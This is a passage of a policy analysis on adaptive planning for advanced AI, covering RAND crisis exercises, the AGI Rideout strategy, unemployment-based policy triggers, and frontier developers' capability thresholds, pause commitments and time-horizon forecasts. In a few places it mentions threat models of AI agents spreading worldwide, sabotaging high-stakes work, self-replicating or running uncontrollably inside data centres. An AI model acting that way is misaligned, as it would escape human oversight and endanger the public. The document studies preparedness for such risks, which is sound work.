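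RAND's experts attended the FAS meeting, and both groups drew on the same circle of security specialists, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. Support from people with a very different strategy is stronger evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes confidential information sharing with AI companies, a government team to assess models, and scenario-based incident response among the steps the United States could take at once. People who want to stop superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) can therefore agree on several first steps with those who only want to be ready for it.

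Most of the FAS options produce information or plans, so they cost much less than data centres or weapons. But information helps only if officials would act differently because of it. With a reliable test, the Two Moonshots players could have learned whether the company had crossed its threshold, but they would still have had to choose between racing China and negotiating with it. And if the government had confirmed the company's claim and the news had leaked, Beijing would have had a stronger reason to hurry or to attack.

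### What the exercises can and cannot show

Crisis exercises are good at revealing gaps in preparation, and an official can find such gaps in an afternoon without a simulation model. The Robot Insurgency players wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first, but used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing more specific. In Europe, players spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance on what would count as one. Shamir and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds beforehand. In an adaptive plan, the thresholds would serve as triggers.

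Exercises also reveal which judgments underlie people's disagreements. Without the exercise, the players in Two Moonshots might have argued about export controls or subsidies without noticing that they disagreed about first-mover advantage. An analyst building a model for an RDM study could use such disagreements to choose which uncertainties to vary.

The exercises cannot show how well a policy performs, because the players follow a prepared story. In Robot Insurgency, the AI agents have spread around the world by the second turn whatever the players advised in the first, so no policy can succeed or fail. Nobody scores the policies for comparison, and no robustness criterion applies. The European exercises come a little closer to testing a policy. In their second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, with few safeguards, and the government loses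 the leverage it had over the first developer. The players thus see one kind of policy stop working when conditions change, but in only one alternative future.

RAND gave the Robot Insurgency players an attack of unknown origin, and they asked for a way to identify attackers. Their request is not evidence that this capability would help. Smith and colleagues propose to supply it in later runs and see whether it makes a difference. A good test would give the capability to some groups, withhold it from others, and include some groups that get a wrong answer from it. The test would need many more than four runs, because groups also differ for reasons unrelated to the capability.

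Of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Notetakers recorded both the capabilities that players named and those that the discussion only implied, so RAND's own views may have influenced the record. Varied groups are useful for collecting ideas, but RAND's count of how many groups raised an idea is weak evidence of how real cabinet members would decide.

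RAND planned from the start to compare results across scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) now combines the 26 games about economic disruption. Comparing two scenarios can show which requests recur, but not how policies would perform over a wider range of futures.

### AGI Rideout

The disagreement about first-mover advantage is also the starting point for *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026. They argue that an all-out race driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting advantage would itself endanger the United States. They want the country to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow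 it.

AGI Rideout is inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. In a related RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr attributes that stability to neither superpower being able to destroy the other's ability to retaliate. The strategy has two main parts. The United States would make its AI companies, data centres and supply chains harder to disrupt, so that a rival would gain little by attacking them. It would also learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, so that a rival who develops one would be less tempted to use it.

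According to an anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the measures include dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, building in spare capacity and protecting key staff. They also include creating a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch foreign programmes. The intelligence centre would do part of the work of the hub that FAS suggested. The reviewer objects that new defence agencies often slow decisions down. The reviewer also doubts that a centre could spot dangerous applications early if, as Frelinger and Mueller argue, nobody can reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI.

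The case for a hedge like this is that racing depends on several assumptions all being true. The reviewer lists five that Frelinger and Mueller question: that America gets to AGI first, that the benefits come quickly, that rivals don't attack beforehand, that the lead lasts, and that society copes with the disruption. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about one in three. Frelinger and Mueller discuss these possibilities in general terms and don't test their strategy over a scenario ensemble. Their aim of avoiding disaster resembles the best-worst-case criterion, but the worst case can't be identified without a set of futures to compare.

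RAND's strategy differs sharply from that of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have a clear threshold for striking. He prefers mutual restraint, better intelligence, continued investment and resilience. However, he relies partly on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive unevenly, in many small steps. He concedes that a single decisive threshold could change leaders' calculations, and a strategy meant to work whatever course AI takes has to cover that case too.

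People who favour racing see the lead itself as an option that expires. The AI developer Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once on export controls and the copying of their models, but that the opportunity would not last. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that the leader in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that only a healthy lead leaves a margin for error on safety. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a country could protect every data centre it has and still fall too far behind to catch up. The anonymous reviewer considers this the main weakness of AGI Rideout and adds that hardening and dispersal would take money and engineers away from research.

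Frelinger and Mueller have a partial answer to this objection, because their strategy does not require the United States to slow down. RAND has also argued that resilience may become a competitive advantage if damaging AI incidents grow more common. An article in Lawfare argues that nuclear deterrence, not AGI, remains the most important element of the race. If that is right, a country that comes second can still deter an attack, though it may lose much of its economic and political influence. The objection is strongest in a fast takeoff and weak if progress is gradual, so it depends on one of the uncertainties the strategy is supposed to withstand. RAND has built a separate mathematical model of the choice to accelerate.

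Advocates of restraint object that the strategy takes no position on how fast AI should be developed. AI Futures' *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean et al.) predicts that the present race will end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and argues for delaying superintelligence until 2040. If that prediction is right, a strategy that doesn't try to slow the race leaves the main danger in place. For example, better defences around a data centre can stop a foreign saboteur without protecting anyone from an uncontrollable AI system running inside it.

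The two plans also conflict in practice. *AI 2040* describes a world in which rival powers can destroy each other's computing capacity, which gives each a reason to keep to the agreement. AGI Rideout would make that capacity harder to destroy. Dispersed data centres would also be harder for inspectors to find and count, and the concealment in Mazarr's version would make this worse. Preparing to continue after an attack could therefore rule out a verified pause. A government that wanted to keep both options could harden the sites it had declared to inspectors and build no secret ones, but even this would weaken the mutual threat that *AI 2040* relies on.

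## Economic policies matched to the pace of job disruption

Players in RAND's exercises kept asking for plans written before the crisis. Companies, scholars and legislators have begun to write such plans for job losses caused by AI. Some match policies to different speeds of disruption, and a few specify the statistic that would trigger a policy.

### Anthropic's three groups

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) sorts nine kinds of policy into three groups. The first is for nearly all scenarios, including those in which AI does little harm to jobs. The second is for moderate disruption, with measurable wage declines and job losses for large parts of the workforce. The third is for fast change, with possibly dramatic job losses and growing inequality. Most of the ideas came from independent researchers, Anthropic's economic advisers or participants in its events.

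| Group | Policy | Main proponents | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Grants of about $10,000 a year to employers who create trainee positions | Abigail Ball and Oren Cass, American Compass | A design, but no trial results |
| | Tax breaks for retraining | Revana Sharfuddin, Mercatus Center | Companies can deduct the cost of AI systems more easily than training |
| | Closing corporate tax loopholes | David Gamage, tax specialist | Governments that act early will have money when they need it |
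| | Faster permits for data centres and power | Anthropic | Connecting a power plant to the grid takes 4 to 6 years |
| Moderate | Aid for workers displaced by automation | Ioana Marinescu; Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning | An earlier programme for workers hurt by trade, with funding of about $700 million a year |
| | Taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small units of text that models process | Lee Lockwood and Anton Korinek | Economic theory about which tax suits which stage of AI |
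| Fast | Public funds that own stakes in AI | Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy, for Britain | Citizens would share in the returns |
| | Value-added tax | John Horton, MIT | 37 of the 38 OECD countries have one |
| | Low-rate tax on business wealth | David Gamage | Companies find it harder to avoid two taxes than one |

Most of this support is argument rather than measured results. The permit figures, for example, measure how long the delays are, but not how many jobs faster approval would create.

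Anthropic describes the first group as policies that "their advocates argue merit consideration" almost regardless of how large the disruption is, but it did not test them. CFG's evaluators scored their twenty policies in each scenario. Nobody did this for Anthropic's nine, and Anthropic names no robustness criterion. It calls the ideas starting points, not recommendations, so the claim that the first group merits consideration in "nearly all scenarios" is best read as a hypothesis.

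The policies in that group fare differently under even a quick stress test. Closing tax loopholes raises revenue whether or not AI displaces anyone. Training grants are less robust, because they could prepare workers for jobs that AI is about to take. Anthropic (2026) itself warns in its *Economic Policy Framework* that retraining and job matching may fail to restore full employment if AI can replace people in most kinds of work. Faster permits could speed up the disruption by letting companies build more data centres sooner. Training grants and faster permits may still be worthwhile, but nobody has shown that they are low-regret.

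The groups also do not clearly separate whether a policy would work in a given future from whether people would need it there. Value-added tax already works in dozens of countries, but Anthropic reserves it for fast change because governments may need the money more if wages shrink as a share of the economy.

A policy matched to a scenario may still need to start before that scenario arrives. In 2025, Anthropic put public stakes in AI companies among the policies for the fast scenario. The 2026 framework has its own three tiers, and the lowest, at about 5 percent unemployment, includes investment accounts that would eventually cover all working-age Americans and could hold shares in AI companies. Anthropic wants the accounts opened early because they take years to grow, and a government that waited for the fast scenario would lose that time.

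A model that Anthropic released in September 2026 lets people explore economic futures, but it can't fill the gap in testing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the model leaves out policy responses. It also calculates output without accounting for whether people who have lost their wages can still buy what the economy produces.

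### Automatic triggers

An automatic economic trigger starts a benefit, tax or retraining fund when an indicator crosses a value set in advance by legislators. The United States has had one since 1970 in its Extended Benefits programme, which lengthens unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. These triggers can activate late and unevenly, as Anthropic notes, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Relying on Congress is also risky. In July 2020 it let a $600 weekly unemployment supplement expire amid claims that the money discouraged people from working, according to *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief from the workers' rights group NELP.

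*Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary by Martin Skladany of Penn State for Harvard's Journal of Law and Technology, proposes extending this approach to AI policy in general. Legislators would pass laws now for several possible futures, arranged like a decision tree. If job losses mounted, one branch would bring extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. If jobs grew, another would bring better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies. Some measures would take effect at a set threshold, while others would follow a sliding scale, such as a tax on the wealthy that rises with income inequality.

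Skladany expects such laws to make legislators think through several futures and to show companies in advance how the rules will change. He also says that legislators could amend the laws at any time. This is sensible, but the more companies expect amendments, the less they can rely on the rules. He gives no trigger values. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption exceeds "defined thresholds", but it does not say what the thresholds are. The New York legislator Alex Bores has proposed an "AI Dividend" of direct payments to Americans. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists a sustained fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) among the dividend's triggers, also without a number.

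Other proposals do include a trigger. A reform of Extended Benefits that Senator Bennet's office (2025) summarised is not specific to AI, but gives three alternative triggers. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported that Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would require regulators and grant programmes to put employment first during high unemployment. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes a tax on company shares that starts only in a crisis, as measured by an index that adds the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 without a job, a measure of underemployment, and roughly twice the gap between inflation and wage growth.

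Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would create a permanent tax on large AI companies, with rates that rise when unemployment is high. The companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would pay for public jobs in fields such as housing and child care. The rates would rise when the "U-4" unemployment rate exceeds 5 percent, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. U-4 includes discouraged workers, who have stopped looking for work because they believe there are no jobs for them. Casar introduced the bill on August 6, 2026, and the House referred it to committee.

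The tax could raise a lot of money even if AI does not replace millions of jobs, although one supporter, the computer scientist Serena Booth, argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) that it will raise little in that case. AI companies could earn a great deal by helping people work better, and the starting rate would bring in $3 billion for every $100 billion of taxable revenue even at full employment.

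### The figures for November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labour force. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year, while prices rose 3.7 percent. One can check the proposed triggers against the monthly series in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

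| Proposal | Trigger | Would it have fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Bennet: 13 more weeks of benefits | Three-month average unemployment of 5.5 percent, nationally or in a state; or a national average 0.5 points above its lowest in the past year; or 5 percent of insured workers unemployed | Not on the national rate, which averaged 4.1 percent, its lowest of the year |
| Schatz: government-wide response | Unemployment above 5.5 percent for two quarters | No |
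| Casar: higher AI tax | U-4 above 5 percent | Almost certainly not; it would take about 1.8 million discouraged workers, several times the usual number |
| Mills: tax on company shares | Index above 37 for six months | No; the index was probably near 24 |
| Anthropic: second tier, with longer unemployment insurance | Unemployment of about 10 percent | No |
| Bores: AI Dividend | Sustained fall in participation, among others | Impossible to tell without a value |

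The figure for Mills's index assumes that employment and underemployment are at his baseline levels. For the index to reach 37 with November's wages and prices, the share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job would have to fall from 80 to about 67 percent. Mills estimates that the index peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis, so his tax would not have started then. He intends this, so that ordinary recessions don't trigger the tax, but workers would have to endure six months of something worse than 2008 before it started.

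The AI Dividend's participation trigger is the closest to being met. Participation fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent in a year, although it has recovered from 61.4 percent in July. Over the same year, the unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent, but the share of adults with a job also fell, from about 59.7 to 59.3 percent. Counting everyone missing from the labour force since November 2025 as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to about 5.1 percent. This is an upper limit, because many of them have probably retired or gone back to school. Still, a trigger that uses only the official rate would miss people who lose their jobs to AI and give up looking. Anthropic recommends also watching participation, wages and underemployment, but doesn't give thresholds for them.

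Economists also disagree about what the report means. One told Rainey's readers it was "awesomely strong", since an economy at full employment has few people left to hire. These national figures don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of retirement, immigration or interest rates.

### A worked example: wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Anthropic cites American evidence that it gets people back to work and covers its own cost through lower benefit spending and higher tax receipts, though results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Suppose a scheme pays half the difference for two years, so a worker who goes from $60,000 to $45,000 receives $7,500 a year. The scheme applies Bennet's second trigger to a smaller group, starting when the three-month average unemployment rate in a list of occupations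 exposed to AI is at least half a percentage point above its lowest in the past year.

The small group makes false alarms likely. If the monthly survey reaches 1,500 people in these occupations and the true rate stays at 3 percent, an average of 45 will be unemployed. Chance alone will often move that number between 35 and 55, or from 2.3 to 3.7 percent. Averaging over three months removes some of the noise, but comparing the result with the year's lowest average brings part of it back, because the lowest average is usually low partly by chance. If each month's sample is independent, the condition would hold by chance in roughly one month in four. National payrolls are noisy too. Employers cut jobs in four of the 13 months to November 2026, and after each of the first three cuts they added at least 160,000 jobs the next month. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*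 (2026) reports that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures. A payroll trigger could therefore fire, or fail to fire, on numbers that later change.

Raising the trigger to a full point would cut false alarms to about one month in a hundred but delay real signals. If unemployment in the exposed occupations rose by 0.1 points a month, the half-point trigger would fire in the sixth month and the one-point trigger in the eleventh. At 0.05 points a month, the one-point trigger would never fire, because the rate would never be much more than 0.6 points above its level a year earlier. After five years, unemployment in these occupations would have doubled to 6 percent, and the scheme would still not have started. Adding a fixed level, like Bennet's 5.5 percent, would eventually catch such a slow rise.

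The signal may also be late because unemployment is a poor measure of what wage insurance covers. The scheme should pay people who quickly accept worse jobs, but they barely appear in the unemployment rate. Graduates who can't find a first job have no previous occupation, so they don't count towards the exposed group, although Anthropic sees early signs of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers. Benefit claims are no more reliable as a signpost. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 did not rise with unemployment. After the trigger fires, states still have to make the payments, and many took months to set up emergency extensions during the pandemic.

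Unemployment in exposed occupations can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Higher interest rates, for example, might lead companies to cancel software projects and lay off programmers. The designers could require a larger rise in exposed occupations than in others, which would filter out a general recession but not a slump confined to software. The opposite error is also possible, because job gains from investment in AI can hide losses elsewhere in the national rate. Rainey links November's growth in manufacturing jobs to such investment.

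Mistaking the cause of a layoff matters little for wage insurance, because a programmer laid off after a rise in interest rates loses the same income as one replaced by AI. It matters more for a tax meant to make AI companies pay for harm they caused. Requiring each worker to prove that AI caused their job loss would be worse than using an imprecise trigger. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* makes a similar point against aid tied to particular industries, citing the restrictive eligibility rules of the old programme for workers hurt by trade. The automation aid in Anthropic's moderate group is modelled on that programme.

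### Whether the grouping serves the developer

Anthropic's 2025 grouping of policies can be criticized for favoring the company. Anthropic has long campaigned for faster permits for AI infrastructure, which it placed among the policies for nearly all scenarios. It placed taxes on tokens and computing, which would reduce its revenue, among the policies to use after workers have been measurably harmed. In an online discussion of *Preparing for AI's economic impact*, one reader asked how seriously anyone would take pollution rules written by Volkswagen. Another replied with a scenario in which Volkswagen's competitors denied that cars were dangerous at all.

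OpenAI's proposals met similar criticism. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* argues that the proposals shift attention from the company's present systems to a future that requires the infrastructure it sells. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels agrees that suspicion is warranted but thinks the ideas deserve serious attention because politicians have offered nothing as comprehensive.

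Anthropic says the taxes deserve serious study even though they would hurt its profits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, according to Osmonbekov. This shows some willingness to pay, but it doesn't show that the tax belongs in the middle group. Casar's bill in effect moves it to the first group, since companies would pay at any level of unemployment. To choose between the two groups, an analyst would compare the harm from an early tax if disruption is mild, such as slower adoption of useful AI, with the revenue lost if disruption is fast and the tax comes late. Anthropic has not published that comparison.

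The 2026 framework gives mixed evidence about Anthropic's motives. Taxes on AI use moved from the middle group to the highest tier, where Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. But the accounts that could hold shares in AI companies moved to the lowest tier. At about 10 percent unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace at which companies displace workers, provided the rules apply to every company. Such rules could reduce its sales. Self-interest could explain why the taxes come later, but it doesn't explain the other two changes well.

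## Capability triggers in AI companies' safety policies

Frontier AI safety policies depend mostly on the developer's own measurements, whereas the unemployment triggers in these economic proposals depend on figures that a government agency publishes every month. The company chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. These policies are still the closest AI governance has come to adaptive plans in daily use. However, the developers appear to have published no scenario ensemble or robustness criterion for them.

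Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of the company's approach, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels". Isaak Mengesha's *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* discusses these levels alongside the other two companies' policies.

| | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
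|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability tests and the pace of AI progress | Four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, ability to sabotage high-stakes work, automated research | Filters on use, security controls, risk reports, logs of all critical AI development |
| OpenAI | Tests and expert assessments of biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | A "High" or "Critical" level of capability | Stronger safeguards and security controls |
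| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | An alert for a Critical Capability Level | Stricter safety requirements |

Most of these triggers are descriptions of capabilities rather than numerical thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Staff have to judge whether a set of test scores shows that a model can do this.

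Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more quantitative. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. The doubling counts only if it is plausible that automation caused much of it and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

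### Two triggers in use

Anthropic acted on its weapons trigger in May 2025, when it released the model Claude Opus 4. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, though it had not established that it did.

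Anthropic had begun preparing the response seven months before it released Opus 4. In October 2024, its page of policy updates outlined four layers of protection (Anthropic 2026): access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, later scans for misuse, and quick fixes for new jailbreaks. This preparation shortened the lead time, as the early runway designs did at Schiphol. Anthropic also eased the security standard about a week before applying it, by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give them one.

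Nobody knows whether this was a false alarm. If no one has built a weapon with Opus 4, that may be because the model was too weak to help or because the safeguards worked. Unlike an unemployment trigger, a safety trigger is hard to evaluate afterwards, because if the response prevents harm, nobody can observe whether harm would have occurred without it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Earlier models had reached only High. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. It also paused those internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

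The pause substituted for safeguards that were not ready when the trigger took effect. A developer that stops using a model can finish its safeguards afterwards, though it loses time. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had objected that the sections on safeguards commit OpenAI to little because they don't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI's response to Astra was stricter than this criticism suggests, since it acted on preliminary results. But its announcement gives neither the amount of work it paused nor a date for resuming, so outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up.

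### Revised triggers and promises to pause

A general promise to pause would work the same way for a whole company. Anthropic made one in 2023, in the first version of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since revised both the triggers and the promise.

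| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longer interval between full evaluations, from three months to six | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them |
| October 2024 | No fixed sixfold buffer between tested models and the dangerous level | Evaluation science could not support a precise buffer |
| October 2024 | Ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically | The level first chosen was not dangerous enough |
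| March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| February 2026 | Promise to delay now depends on competitors | A lone pause could let careless developers set the pace |
| July 2026 | Automated-research threshold excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays steady or slows | Such a trend might continue without accelerating |

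OpenAI has narrowed its framework too. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk.

Experience prompted some of Anthropic's changes. A review of the policy's first year found that one round of tests was three days late and that the tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Adaptive planners expect to correct rules that prove unworkable. In both these cases, however, Anthropic relaxed the rule it had missed, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that rewrites its own missed target is learning from experience or weakening its commitment. Not all the revisions relaxed the policy. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in its governance structure, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

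The February 2026 change matters most. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy now promises a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
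- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards.

Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the case that motivated the rewrite. A close race is also the usual situation. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it no longer promises to. This may be more honest than a promise it would break under pressure, but it is less useful to a government or rival that wants to plan around Anthropic's behaviour, especially since Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation applies.

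On November 10, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for the automated-research trigger. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In February, it had already called it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the threshold. In August, it estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned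 towards thinking they had not.

Basing decisions on forecasts is sensible because test results show how fast research was going months earlier. Anthropic acknowledges in its filings that it has previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check an undisclosed forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

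On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic would also now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. For the threshold, the policy prescribes security research, comprehensive logs, alignment tests and outside review, but none of the measures Amodei announced. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents those measures as first steps towards legislation he wants Congress to pass. Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, but anyone who relied on the policy to predict its response would have been wrong.

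### The lead-time rule

If a developer will stop whenever its safeguards aren't ready, it can set a trigger close to the danger level. Otherwise it must start preparing earlier, and a simple formula shows how much earlier.

Suppose a capability doubles every D months and a response takes L months. During the preparation, the capability doubles L/D times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). For the response to be ready when the capability becomes dangerous, preparation must begin at:

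trigger = danger level × 2^(−L/D)

METR's time horizon gives a scale for this calculation: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that by November 2026 the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months and public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

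For a response that needs 24 months, such as building much more secure data centres or passing and enforcing a law, the trigger must be about 1/11 of the danger level if the doubling time is seven months, and about 1/102 if it is 3.6 months. If the danger began at tasks of 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, the trigger would be 93 hours at the slower rate and 10 hours at the faster one. The danger level and the 24 months are only illustrations, but at the faster rate models would already have passed the trigger, about five months before reaching 27 hours. They would reach 1,000 hours in another 19 months, too soon for a 24-month response that starts now.

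The next table gives the trigger, in hours, for other combinations.

| Time needed for the response | D = 3 months | D = 3.6 months | D = 5 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 250 | 315 | 435 | 552 |
| 12 months | 63 | 99 | 189 | 305 |
| 24 months | 4 | 10 | 36 | 93 |

A model at 27 hours is 5.2 doublings away from 1,000 hours, so the response comes too late if it takes more than 5.2 doubling times. A 24-month response, for example, comes too late if the doubling time is below 4.6 months. Scenario discovery looks for simple conditions of this kind, though here algebra is enough to find one.

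Responding faster can help more than improving the forecast. At the current pace, with capability doubling every 3.6 months, cutting the lead time from 24 months to 12 raises the trigger from 10 hours to 99, a level models have not yet reached. The lead time includes the wait for the next test. Capability grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so a longer interval between evaluations requires a lower trigger.

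Anthropic's old sixfold buffer was a rule of the same type. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the company's example baseline, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months, longer than the seven months between the ASL-3 outline and the release of Opus 4. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's automated-research threshold, it lasts less than five months. Anthropic had good reason to doubt the exact number, but a company without a stated buffer still relies on one implicitly, and outsiders can't check whether that buffer is large enough.

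### How far to trust the doubling time

The doubling time D is a forecast, even when analysts estimate it from past data. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. Someone who used their headline figure of seven months would have set the trigger nine times too high, given the pace METR later measured.

The formula also magnifies small errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task, and the doubling times change by less than 10 percent. That is reassuring about the trend, but a 10 percent change in a doubling time of 3.6 months moves the 24-month trigger from 10 hours to 6 or 15 hours.

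The time horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler finds that a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At 12 hours, models would still have passed the 10-hour trigger, but not the 15-hour one.

Forecasters have found the trend hard to predict even a few months ahead. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her predictions already felt much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR's tasks had changed. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With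 a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would take about 13 months to grow from the lower value to the higher one, so a single measurement can leave more than a year of uncertainty about when a model crosses a trigger.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress through the easier range can make the long-run doubling time look shorter than it will be for harder tasks.

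The opposite error is possible if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the doubling time is 3.6 months for a year and 1.8 months for the next. Capability then doubles ten times in 24 months, so a trigger placed 24 months ahead of a danger at 1,000 hours would have to be set at about one hour, a level models passed long ago.

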